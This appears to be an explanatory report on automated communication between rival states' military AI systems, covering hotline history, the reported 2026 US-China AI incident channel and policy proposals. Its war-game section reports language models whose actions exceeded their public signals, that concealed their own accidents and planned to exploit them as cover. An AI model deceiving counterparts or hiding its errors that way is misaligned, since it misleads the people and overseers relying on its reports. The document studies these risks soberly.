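# Automated communication between rival states' AI systems in a crisis: false data, failure and human fallback

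## What an automated crisis channel is and what exists today

An automated crisis channel links the computer systems of two rival states. One state's system sends messages that the other's reads, and may act on, before any person has handled them. The messages could be warnings, sensor readings or proposals. No pair of rivals has publicly acknowledged running such a link, but many governments have a hotline, a standing link for urgent messages between people. Interest in automated channels comes from the spread of AI through armed forces. If weapons and warning systems react within seconds, a message that an official has to write may arrive too late.

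### Why rivals built hotlines

Escalation is a step that raises the level of violence or threat in a conflict. States sometimes escalate on purpose, but they can also do it without meaning to. Suppose one side moves its bombers to safer airfields because it fears an attack. The other side's satellites detect the movement, which also looks like preparation for an attack, so its commanders put their missile force on alert. The first side now has more reason to fear an attack. Neither government wants a war, and both are responding sensibly to what they can observe, but they cannot observe each other's reasons.

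A signal (a statement or act meant to tell a rival what one intends) can break this loop if it arrives in time and the rival believes it. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) gives a recent example. In 2020 American defence officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack that October. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly reassured his Chinese counterpart over a military telephone link that he would call ahead if an attack were coming. Equipment can also start this kind of scare without anyone intending it. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a missile that came down in Pakistan, and the Indian government took two days to explain publicly what had happened.

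The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow for a crisis. The Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled praying that the messenger would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl." One long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. By the end, Khrushchev was replying over Radio Moscow because a public broadcast was faster than diplomatic channels.

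The two governments signed a hotline agreement in June 1963, and the link opened on August 30 of that year. It carried text, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. Each end had teleprinters, which are typewriters that print what arrives over a wire. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Officials preferred writing because interpreting speech on the spot is prone to mistakes, and because advisers can study a written message before their leader answers it. The early link was fragile (a Finnish farmer ploughed through the cable in 1965). The two sides later added satellite circuits, fax and email, but kept it as a link for text.

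A message from June 1967 shows what such a link can do. During the Six Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. This would have looked to the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean like American warplanes heading into the war. Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were on their way and that their only purpose was to investigate. Radar could have shown that the aircraft were coming, but not why Johnson had sent them.

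It's hard to judge how much hotlines have helped overall. As Ruhl points out, governments classify most of their crisis communications, and nobody can see how past crises would have gone without a hotline. Even when two states install a link and avoid a war, improving relations may explain both. A hotline also does nothing if the other side doesn't answer. The record supports only the claim that a direct link has sometimes carried a useful message at a dangerous moment. Because that record is of people talking to people, it applies only partly to machines.

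### Five degrees of automation

Arguments about "AI hotlines" often go wrong because people have different degrees of automation in mind. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, a US autonomous craft in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants its Chinese counterpart to know that whatever the craft does next is unintended. The table below shows how five possible designs, each automated to a different degree, would handle that message.

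| Degree | How a message travels | The stray craft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open text | People write it and people read it. | An American officer writes that the craft is out of contact and that nobody ordered its course. A Chinese officer translates the note and passes it up. |
| 2. Fixed forms | People fill in and read a form that both sides agreed beforehand. | The officer enters the type of craft, its last position, the time of lost contact and whether it carries weapons. |
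| 3. Machine drafting | AI drafts, translates or summarises. A person approves the message and a person reads it. | Software fills in the form from the craft's own records. At the other end, software produces a Chinese summary for the duty officer. |
| 4. Supervised exchange | The two systems send each other data while people watch and can step in. | The American control system sends positions straight to a Chinese system, which plots them on screens in a command post. |
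| 5. Autonomous exchange | The two systems settle terms and carry them out, within limits that people set earlier. | The Chinese system offers to keep ships clear of an area for ten minutes if the American system shuts the craft down. The American system accepts, and both act. |

Only supervised and autonomous exchange are automated channels in the strict sense, since in the other designs a person handles every message before anything happens. The line between those two is less firm than it appears in the table. Suppose China connects the incoming positions to its ships' air defences as well as to the screens in the command post. The officers are still watching, but the data can now help trigger a shot before any of them speaks, and the American side would have no way of knowing. One state can therefore turn a supervised exchange into something close to an autonomous one by changing how its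 own systems are connected.

Most existing links between rivals are near the top of the table. The Washington-Moscow hotline carries open text. According to Ruhl, China and the United States have two publicly known crisis links, a hotline between the capitals dating from 1998 and a telephone link between the militaries added in 2008. Both are for people to use. Since 1988, centres in Washington and Moscow have also exchanged notifications, which are messages in an agreed form that report an event, such as a missile test, and contain no request.

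It is harder to tell whether states already use machines to draft messages. No government has publicly described using a language model on a link with a rival, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice if one did. A message that software drafted and an officer approved looks like any other, perhaps even to the recipient.

No supervised or autonomous channel between rivals is publicly known. Washington and Moscow came nearest in June 2000, when they agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would watch missile-launch data from both countries' early-warning systems. The centre never opened. One working relative exists outside crisis communication. Monitoring stations under the nuclear test-ban treaty, some of them on the soil of rival states, send readings automatically to an international centre in Vienna, which shares them with member governments. That network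 has shown that rivals will let machines pass measurements along. But the readings go through a neutral body, and they serve to detect explosions after the fact, so the network offers no experience of machines exchanging warnings while two forces face each other. (Secret links could exist, of course.)

### The US-China channel of 2026

The newest link between rival states is about AI, but as far as anyone has said, it doesn't connect their AI systems. Headlines about an "AI hotline" make this easy to miss.

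In June 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first bilateral talks on AI risk, Ruhl proposed something close to an automated crisis channel. The two countries would either set up a dedicated line or explicitly agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl modeled the proposal on the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which committed each side to tell the other about certain accidents and planned missile launches. An AI version could also require notice of large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. The proposal's appeal was partly political, because the two governments could adopt it without first settling their dispute over advanced chips.

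On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their short statement did not set up inspections or a communication link, and it did not restrict any other military use of AI.

The channel came out of trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). By the end of that week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced an agreement.

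The two governments' announcements nearly match. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on a Friday night, and the Chinese State Council published its announcement on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two wordings side by side. In the American version, the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version has "AI incidents". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House also announced an agreement by both sides to use the new term. Yet the State Council kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official news agency's notice of the agreement. The difference probably has no practical effect today, because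 everyone involved knows what the words refer to. To most researchers, though, superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability, which would be a much narrower subject for an alert system than AI in general. A computer program that matches incidents against a definition can't ask which meaning is intended, as a person could, so somebody would have to write the answer into it.

China and the United States would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, China's foreign ministry said, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story. Ruhl's stray craft would be both an AI incident and a military crisis, and neither government has said publicly which channel would carry the warning.

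Bessent returned to the plan on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that Washington and Beijing had settled on a direct line over which each could warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His description fits a channel in which officials alert each other in open text or on fixed forms, and nothing in it suggests that machines would exchange data.

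Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The meeting lasted an hour and took place amid new American restrictions on AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

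The first version would rule out any autonomous exchange between military systems, and perhaps some supervised ones, because moving a ship or raising an alert is a military decision. The second would permit nearly all such exchanges, because holding fire for ten minutes isn't a major operation. Either version goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the public account rests on Bessent's remarks, and by the end of November neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

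The incident channel has similar practical gaps. When the governments announced it, Berkowitz observed that nobody outside them knew which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. By early December 2026 neither detail was public, and neither government had said who staffs the two ends, at what hours, in which language, or how soon a reply is due. Both had promised another round of the AI dialogue for November, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

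The missing details matter because an alert line whose staff answer within a day would be adequate for exchanging information about a dangerous model but useless for a craft ten minutes from a Chinese destroyer.

### The case for automating, and three dangers

The usual argument for having AI systems communicate directly is speed. Chinese experts write of a "battlefield singularity" and Western experts of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting that moves at machine speed and may escape human control. Ruhl also imagines a civilian emergency in which an advanced AI system in a third country starts accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing might then have only minutes to work together. An ordinary text hotline could quickly use up that time, because someone has to notice the event, draft a message and get it approved, and someone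 at the other end has to translate it and find a person with the authority to respond.

Message volume is a separate problem. The 1963 hotline was for rare messages between leaders. If the United States deploys autonomous craft in the thousands, as it intends to, lost contacts and near-collisions could become routine. A machine could report every incident, but duty officers would have to choose which ones to report, and the other side couldn't tell whether an unreported incident was a minor fault or a concealed probe.

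Translation also delays messages written in open text, and a bad translation can do real harm. Software can shorten the delay, and an agreed code for "lost contact, unarmed" needs hardly any translation. These are good reasons to use machine drafting or fixed forms, but not to take people out of the exchange.

Speed and volume are a reason to automate, though a narrower one than advocates sometimes suggest. In 1962 much of the delay came from carrying messages, and the hotline largely removed it. People still need time to decide what to say and whether to believe what they hear, and a faster channel doesn't shorten that time unless the machine also makes the decisions. Automation therefore helps most when the message is a measurement that another machine can use directly, such as the position of a stray craft. It helps much less with a message like Johnson's in 1967, which was valuable because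 it stated a purpose, since one person has to form the purpose and another has to judge whether it is sincere.

These gains come with three dangers. The most obvious is false data. A sensor may be faulty, a government may lie, or a third party may use spoofing, which means making a false message or sensor reading pass as genuine. Authentication, which proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, helps against some forgeries but does not show whether the message is true. A broken radar can send authenticated readings that are wrong. The receiving state therefore needs verification data, meaning readings or records of its own, or ones it has reason to trust, to check what the other side reports. Even several such checks may offer less protection than their number suggests. If two sensors run the same flawed software, one fault can make both give false readings, which engineers call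 a common-cause failure.

Over-reliance is a different kind of danger because it can grow while everything is working. People who supervise a machine that is nearly always right tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. Many automated systems are also brittle, meaning they fail abruptly on inputs unlike those they were built or trained for. Crises between armed rivals are rare and strange almost by definition, so officers who have learned to trust the system over months of routine traffic may find that it performs worst in a crisis, when they most need it.

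The remaining danger is a mismatch of protocols, the rules that fix what each message means. Both systems can work as designed, with accurate data, and still mislead each other. For example, "level 2" might mean high alert on one side's scale and low alert on the other's. An officer who found the message odd would ask about it, but a program would just process the number. One protection is an interpretable protocol, which a person can read and check. Another is a fallback, the agreed procedure by which people take over when the automated channel fails or someone doubts it. Both sides must also agree on what using the fallback means. If one side cuts the link so that its officers can telephone, and the other side's rules treat a dead link as a sign of attack, the fallback would itself escalate the crisis.

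## Deciding what the systems may exchange and commit to

Two states that want an automated channel must first agree on what their systems may use it for. This is separate from how far to automate, because an officer can bargain over a telephone and a computer can send a simple notification with nobody watching. The possible uses fall into four scopes: notifying, sharing data, keeping forces apart and bargaining. The table applies them to the stray American craft from Ruhl's scenario, now heading for a Chinese destroyer.

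| Scope | Example message | What the states gain | Authority they delegate | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | "Craft lost contact at 02:10. Unarmed." | The rival hears of the event early, from the side responsible. | The system decides that an event is worth reporting, and discloses it. | A false alarm or a leaked secret. A second message can often correct the first. |
| Share data | The craft's position, every few seconds | The rival can follow the craft and compare the readings with its own. | The system releases a stream that nobody reviews first. | A wrong reading enters the rival's picture of events. The stream also reveals what the sender's sensors can do. |
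| Keep forces apart | "Turning east. Keep five kilometres clear." | Craft avoid each other without waiting for officers. | The system moves craft, under rules that people agreed earlier. | A collision, or lost ground if only one side follows the rule. |
| Bargain | "We will shut the craft down if you hold fire for ten minutes." | The systems can solve a problem that nobody foresaw. | The system chooses terms and commits the state to them. | An unwanted concession, an unintended threat, or a broken promise that looks like bad faith. |

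Notifying and sharing data differ mainly in timing. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides about AI developers, makes a similar distinction: information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, while an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority. Between rival militaries, the timing also changes what silence means. Silence is normal on a link for notifications, but on a link that carries a position every few seconds, a gap could mean that a radio has failed or that the sender has something to hide, and the receiving side has to guess which.

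A machine that bargains has to choose the terms itself. In the other three scopes, officials can decide in peacetime which notices, readings and manoeuvres a machine may send, and in a crisis it only supplies the values. The boundary is a little blurry. If both governments have already approved a swap of "shutdown" for "ten minutes without fire", a system that proposes the swap is applying a rule that people wrote, so it makes sense to count this as keeping forces apart. The system is bargaining once it may ask for thirty minutes, or for anything else the governments haven't approved.

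### A narrow proposal: voluntary notices between civilians

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has described one version of the notification scope in some detail. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, recommended a dedicated link for urgent AI incidents, such as an autonomous system that malfunctions, a model that non-state actors steal and spread, or a compromised AI system that attacks infrastructure in several countries. The recommendation came after President Trump's visit to Beijing in 2026 and before the two governments agreed on their own incident channel.

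Their case rests largely on the failings of the existing links. A call on the military telephone link requires 48 hours' notice. Chinese officials did not answer calls on the hotline between the capitals after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Even when someone answers, they may not know enough about AI to judge what the caller is describing.

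The proposed channel would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. It would carry technical facts about incidents, and the two sides would keep it working by using it routinely between emergencies. Civilian agencies would host it, since communication over military links is especially likely to stop during a political dispute. For the United States, Karson and Koh suggest the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator.

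They also exclude intelligence exchange, wider disputes over AI governance, and attribution, meaning any statement about who was responsible. Excluding attribution is probably the most useful restriction in the proposal. It lets one state describe a fault, which can help the other protect itself, without making an accusation that the other would be under pressure to answer and might deny. It also limits the harm from a mistake, because a notice that accuses nobody and promises nothing is easy to withdraw.

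It's less clear that a channel can be limited to facts. A machine can read "contact lost at 02:10" from a log, but "malfunction" is a claim about intent, since it means that nobody ordered what happened. Whether anyone ordered it may be what the rival most wants to know in a crisis, and that can't be established from a log. An automated version of the IAPS channel could therefore fill in the time, place and type of system, but a person would have to vouch for any claim of malfunction.

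The narrow scope also leaves a lot out. Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. One stray craft near one destroyer might not qualify, and a civilian office might not learn of it in time. Because the scheme is voluntary, the other side couldn't tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened, that the government had chosen not to report it, or that the government didn't know. Karson and Koh concede that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped, but argue that waiting for better ones would take too long.

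A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would close part of the gap by adding shared definitions, routine information sharing and a joint review after each incident. It includes military as well as civilian subgroups and would adapt existing defence links for incidents in the physical world, such as the stray craft. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a more modest aim of regular contact in which technical experts share information and research without trading concessions. Such exchanges have some support in China too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China US launch AI dialogue*, has called for reciprocal exchange on incident reporting and on methods for evaluating models.

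These proposals all concern contact between people. Automating the notices would save some minutes, but several of the failures that Karson and Koh described were political. A machine can keep acknowledging messages while the government that runs it refuses to talk, and the sender might wrongly think that someone had read the warning.

### A wider proposal: rules for machines that meet

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for autonomous craft in the air and at sea. The model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their ships. The paper also drew on maritime prize law, the old European rules on which ships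 a captain could attack or seize. Those captains were out of touch with their governments, much like an autonomous craft without a radio link, so a rival needed to know what rules they would follow on their own.

The agreement would cover three of the four scopes. States could share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, consult each other about incidents (possibly over a hotline) and follow common rules when their craft meet. As supporting measures, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could mark their craft with paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are, and declare some areas off limits to autonomous systems.

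Rules of behaviour are much easier to check than limits on programming, because an outsider can see whether a rival's craft turns away but can't inspect its software. The best rules would also enforce themselves, because a state would hurt itself by breaking them. One candidate is a "shoot-second" policy, under which a state announces that its craft will fire only if fired on. If every state adopts this policy, none has a reason to fire first.

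CNAS is frank about how such rules fail. Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to follow procedures that a submarine could carry out only by surfacing, where it was easy to attack. The advantage of breaking the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Agreements can also survive without doing enough. China and the United States signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet dangerous incidents continued. Markings have problems of their own. A state could paint them on falsely, and a marking that the rival trusts but misunderstands may be worse than none. (CNAS later took up the subject again, in a project on rules for autonomous craft that looked five to fifteen years ahead, as Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes.)

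Automating the rules raises further difficulties. A craft that has lost contact can't receive an instruction to keep five kilometres clear, so the rule has to be programmed into it before it leaves port. If a craft always turns away, a rival can herd it out of disputed waters, and a government that sees this happen will be tempted to make its craft give way less often. The shoot-second policy depends on the craft detecting correctly that someone has fired on it. A false reading could start an exchange of fire even though both sides' machines follow the agreement exactly, and each automated reply can then trigger another.

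Even so, errors are easier to contain under this scope, because people choose the permitted moves in advance and can choose ones that are easy to reverse. A craft that turns east by mistake can turn back, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken shot. An agreement that covered courses and distances but not weapons would therefore delegate much less than one with a shoot-second rule, though both count as keeping forces apart.

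### What happened when models played rival leaders

No state is known to have let its system bargain with a rival's in a crisis, so the evidence on what to let these systems exchange and commit to comes from games. The most detailed is a February 2026 simulation described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

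On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, and then chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action that it actually took. Both came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the scores Payne gave them, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Payne used the scores to measure how far actions differed from signals.

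| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Claude's signals were less accurate when its moves were higher on the ladder, which the averages don't show. Below 200 points, 84% of its moves matched its signals. Between 200 and 500 points, only 27% did, and 70% went further than Claude had announced. Above 500 points, 60% went further. This matters for a crisis channel because a rival that had learned to trust Claude's signals during the quiet turns would have trusted them most when they were becoming less accurate.

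The match rates probably overstate how often the models' actions matched their signals at the lower end of the scale. Payne counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal, and all the options from a formal protest to general mobilisation lie between 3 and 100. A model that signalled a protest (3 points) and then sent forces across the border (50 points) would count as a match. This simplification may be acceptable for a nuclear crisis, but it makes the match rates of little use for a dispute over a stray craft, which would play out entirely among those lower options.

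Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the lowest of which was announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", the game had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. The game disclosed the accident only to that model and showed its rival just the more violent action. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

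Although the game prompted the models to consider disclosing their accidents, none told its rival that an act had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion. Claude reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", and Gemini planned to use the impression of recklessness to secure its gains. Models also mistook their rivals' accidents for deliberate policy. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted a "consistent escalation bias", and Gemini read another as proof that Claude would break international norms to avoid looking weak.

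Payne compares this to the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The comparison is plausible, but Payne supports it with quotations and doesn't count how often rivals misread accidents. The game may also have encouraged the mistake. For each model, it kept a record of occasions when the rival had gone far beyond what it signalled, and Payne's example of that record has the heading "significant past deceptions". The record would have included any accident that took the rival far enough beyond its signal, so a careful person reading it might have drawn the same conclusion.

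An accident can make an honest message false. GPT-5.2, close to defeat with a deadline approaching, ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned the order into an all-out nuclear attack. If the model had sent that description over a channel, it would have accurately described the plan but not the attack that was happening.

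Payne claims that high mutual credibility sped up conflict in the study, whereas theories of deterrence usually predict that two sides that believe each other's threats will be careful. Two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible reached the nuclear level on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which each side believes the other's threats and escalates faster.

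The evidence for the trap is thin because it comes from games that models played against themselves, with only one game per model. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were equally credible to each other, but their game lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility and reached the nuclear level on turn 1. The Claude and GPT-5.2 pairs also played different scenarios. The three games do show that being believed isn't enough to keep the peace. Peace depends on what each side believes the other will do, and a channel that delivered threats more reliably could make matters worse.

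Deadlines had a more consistent effect, and they are more relevant here because the case for automated channels is that time is short. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, a state that tested GPT-5.2 as its negotiating system only in exercises without deadlines could easily have concluded that it was safe.

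Eight of the 30 options were concessions, including a proposal for a ceasefire, and no model chose any of them on any turn. This may be the most discouraging result for bargaining. The closest the models came was returning to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats also worked poorly, with only 27% of 285 explicit conditional threats followed by a less aggressive move from the rival.

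The rules of the game explain part of this. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the more forceful action generally won ground. Real bargaining depends on outcomes that both sides prefer to a fight, and the scoring offered few. A model also saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action the rival had already taken. The game therefore couldn't test whether signals can warn the other side before something happens, which is the purpose of a crisis channel.

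### Older games and a newer benchmark

Earlier studies found similar tendencies in older models. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and that most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Peaceful actions were more common overall. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was framed.

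Developers have replaced the models in both studies several times, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest and don't measure how often a current system would escalate. They still matter because the same worry has persisted as models and methods have changed.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The scenarios covered escalation, arms control, seeking nuclear weapons, and preventing other states from getting them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. Each time, the model chose from a short list of options shown in random order.

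In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Averaged across the models, this combined share was 31% when the model was advising North Korea and about 10% when it was advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

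The models were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This is a serious defect in a negotiator, because if a system would make a threat on one run and offer talks on the next, given the same facts, the rival can't learn much about the state's intentions from any one message.

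Some of this variation comes from the randomness with which language models normally choose their words, which the researchers left in. A state could turn it down to make the system respond more consistently to identical input, but two crises never produce identical input. A more consistent system would also not necessarily be more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

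The arms-control scenarios come closest to bargaining. They asked the models whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM refused in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often than not. When the researchers reran a small sample with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached. This suggests that the refusal rates overstate the models' opposition to agreements, since models forced to choose between yes and no may have refused deals they would have tried to amend. Negotiators need to amend deals, and a benchmark of single multiple-choice questions can't test whether the models do this well.

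None of these studies tested a state's real system, and in each one the researchers wrote the role and the stakes. Payne designed one of the two leaders to be "unpredictable" and "cunning", and told the models in one scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive. Payne replies that the prompts can't explain everything, because the three models behaved very differently under identical instructions. That is a good argument that the prompts didn't cause the differences between models, but they may well have raised the general level of violence in all three. Newer versions have since replaced the models that Payne tested, and a military system would have its own training, instructions and limits.

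The results still show that a capable model can say one thing and do another, stay silent about its own accidents, and change its behaviour when a deadline appears. A state that wants to let its system bargain should therefore have to show that the system doesn't do these things in tests that resemble the crisis it would face, and no published study comes close to showing this.

### People facing a rival with AI

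Human players provide a useful contrast, although the best-known experiment tested something different. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a crisis game (described in its *Algorithmic Stability*) for 29 people who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led one nuclear power against another over a threatened ally. Unknown to them, the organisers had scripted the rival to escalate over three rounds whatever the players did. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups, one with intelligence about how far the rival relied on AI and one that knew only that the rival had some AI.

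In most respects this made no significant difference. Both groups combined diplomacy with economic, informational and military measures, and they judged the risk of nuclear escalation about equally. Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and get clear messages to the other side's leaders. In Payne's games, by contrast, no model offered even a symbolic concession. But the two games had different rules, so we can't conclude from comparing them that people are better at this than machines.

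The one significant difference came in the last round, after the rival had launched widespread conventional strikes. Players who knew about the rival's AI replied with limited strikes. Those who didn't know chose a more aggressive response, though still short of nuclear weapons, and argued that they had to escalate to de-escalate. CSIS suggests that ignorance of a rival's AI may itself escalate a crisis, since a state may probe or strike harder to make up for what it doesn't know.

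This is one significant result out of at least six comparisons, with 29 players, so chance could have produced it. If it holds up, it is a reason for each side to describe plainly to the other, in peacetime, where AI enters its decisions, since no sensor stream would contain that information. A state might still refuse for fear that its rival would exploit the description. In the same game, the players who knew about the rival's AI discussed ways to spoof and confuse the software that advised its leaders.

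### Could a state explain its own AI's accident?

All four scopes assume that when something goes wrong, the side at fault can say so and the other side may believe it. Fujimoto and Benz doubt this. They build on 2023 remarks by the AI policy researcher Chris Meserole that it would be exceedingly hard to calm a crisis after a military AI system's accident looked like an attack. Governments normally clear up misunderstandings by offering evidence until both sides accept an account of what happened. AI models can fail in ways that even their makers struggle to explain, and nobody can promise that the same failure won't happen again. A state might therefore tell the truth about an accident and still lack convincing evidence. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that rivals need communication protocols suited to AI before they deploy autonomous weapons.

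CNAS has pointed out that when an autonomous system opens fire, the other side may not know whether any human intended it. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. If "the AI did it" became an accepted excuse, some government would eventually use it to hide a deliberate act, so a rival has good reason to doubt even a state that is telling the truth. Some models in Payne's games planned to exploit their own accidents, a small example of this temptation.

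But the argument conflates the question of why the system failed with a rival's other likely question, whether anyone ordered the act and whether more is coming. The first may indeed be impossible to answer, but a state can offer evidence on the second without understanding its own software. It can ground the rest of the fleet, give the position of every similar craft, let the rival disable the stray one, and hold its other forces still. These steps are persuasive because a state preparing an attack would be reluctant to take them. When India's missile came down in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan held its fire for the two days before it had any public explanation. Restraint was easier in that case because the missile carried no warhead and the two countries weren't in a crisis, but the case does suggest that restraint needn't wait for a full technical account.

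As CNAS notes, states have often had to wonder whether a rival's soldiers were following orders. AI makes this problem harder. A government can discipline an officer who disobeyed and keep the rest of the army in service, but if the fault is in software that runs on a thousand craft, grounding all of them may be the only convincing assurance. A government might refuse to do that in a crisis, when it thinks it needs them most.

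Fujimoto and Benz are probably right that explanations will be weak, but wrong to make so much depend on them. The timing of a message may matter more. A notice that a craft has stopped responding is easier to believe if it arrives ten minutes before the craft reaches the destroyer than if it arrives after the craft has opened fire, because a state planning an attack would be unlikely to announce it. Sending the early notice requires no bargaining and very little delegated authority, but both sides must already have agreed on what "stopped responding" means.

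## Agreeing on messages that both sides read the same way

The phrase "stopped responding" could mean different things to two navies. One might count a craft as out of contact after ten seconds of silence, the other only after ten minutes. Both rules are sensible, and officers on each side could read the other's notice without noticing anything odd. A shared form wouldn't help, since both navies would write the same words in the same box.

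### Five layers of agreement

A message works as intended only if both systems agree on five layers: transport, format, vocabulary, meaning and action. The table uses the notice about the stray American craft as its example. Each row shows something that can go wrong at one layer even if every layer above it works.

| Layer | What both sides must settle | How the notice can still fail |
|---|---|---|
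| Transport | How a message travels, and to whom | It reaches a ministry in Beijing but not the destroyer. |
| Format | Which fields a message has, and in what order | The time of lost contact arrives in the field for the time of sending. |
| Vocabulary | Which words, codes and units may fill a field | The sender gives a distance in yards, and the receiver reads metres. |
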